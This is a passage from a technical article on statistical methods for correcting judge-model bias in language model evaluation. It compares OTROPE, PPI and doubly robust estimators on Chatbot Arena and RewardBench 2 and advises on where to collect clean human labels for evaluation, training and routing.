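The weights wᵢ add up to 1. Optimal transport sets them so that the embeddings of the weighted old answers are as close as possible to those of the new ones. The method needs no probabilities from either model, so it works with models that developers can access only through an API.

Suppose the old model wrote 90% plain answers and 10% confident ones, while the new model writes equal numbers of each. The judge scores plain answers correctly on average but overrates confident ones by 0.30. PPI subtracts 0.03, but the new model's scores are too high by 0.15 on average. If the embeddings separate the two styles, OTROPE gives each style half the weight and subtracts 0.15.

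Xiang and colleagues tested it on human preferences from Chatbot Arena and RewardBench 2. They estimated how often a target model's answers would beat other models' answers, using small language models as judges. The table gives the average error in percentage points over ten runs.

| Target | PPI | Doubly robust | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Chatbot Arena | 8.6 | 8.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Chatbot Arena | 7.5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
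| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RewardBench 2 | 13.9 | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers, RewardBench 2 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 7.1 |

The gains on Chatbot Arena are clear, but OTROPE's lead of 2.2 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be chance, because its error had a standard deviation of 7.7 points between runs. The doubly robust method also had to estimate its weights with a classifier, because the models' probabilities were unavailable.

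OTROPE assumes that the old answers cover the same region of the embedding space as the new ones, and that the judge makes similar errors on answers with similar embeddings. The water example shows how the second assumption can fail. Two answers that give a boiling point of 90 °C, one for sea level and one for 3,000 metres, may have nearly identical embeddings. A judge who remembers only the sea-level figure would reject both, although the second is correct.

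The guaranteed rate of improvement is also slow. If the embeddings effectively vary in five dimensions, halving the part of the error that depends on clean labels can take 32 (2⁵) times as many labels. An accurate judge avoids this problem because its labels need little correction.

### Where to collect clean labels

To evaluate a policy, developers should collect clean labels on a random sample of that policy's own answers. They can use a fixed set of labelled old answers to detect a change in the judge, but not to detect that the new answers are harder to judge. To compare two versions of a policy, developers should label both versions' answers to the same prompts. Li found that concentrating labels on tasks where the judge's verdicts on the two versions differed produced intervals of 15.0 points, slightly wider than the 14.2 points from random sampling with PPI++.

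A training signal has to correct different kinds of answer by different amounts, as CleanRM and Meta-Router try to do. If the judge overrates a policy by 0.15 on average, PPI can correct the policy's estimated success rate, but subtracting 0.15 from every score would have no effect on GRPO, which already subtracts the group average. Jin and Syrgkanis come closer to this kind of correction than the other evaluation studies because their method chooses a model for each prompt, but their tests don't separate judge error from the true outcome.

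The clean labels for training therefore need to cover each kind of answer that the judge may treat differently. If one kind makes up 5% of the policy's output, a random sample of 200 answers would contain only about ten examples of it. Developers can label more of these if they record the sampling probabilities and weight the labels to correct for the oversampling. They also need new labels as the policy changes, since both its answers and the judge's error rates may shift.

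Router operators can address both faults by sending a small random share of queries to randomly chosen models and having trusted judges label the answers. Choosing the models at random removes hidden confounding, and the trusted labels remove the usual judge's bias. If the usual judge also scores these answers, operators can measure its bias for each model and kind of query.
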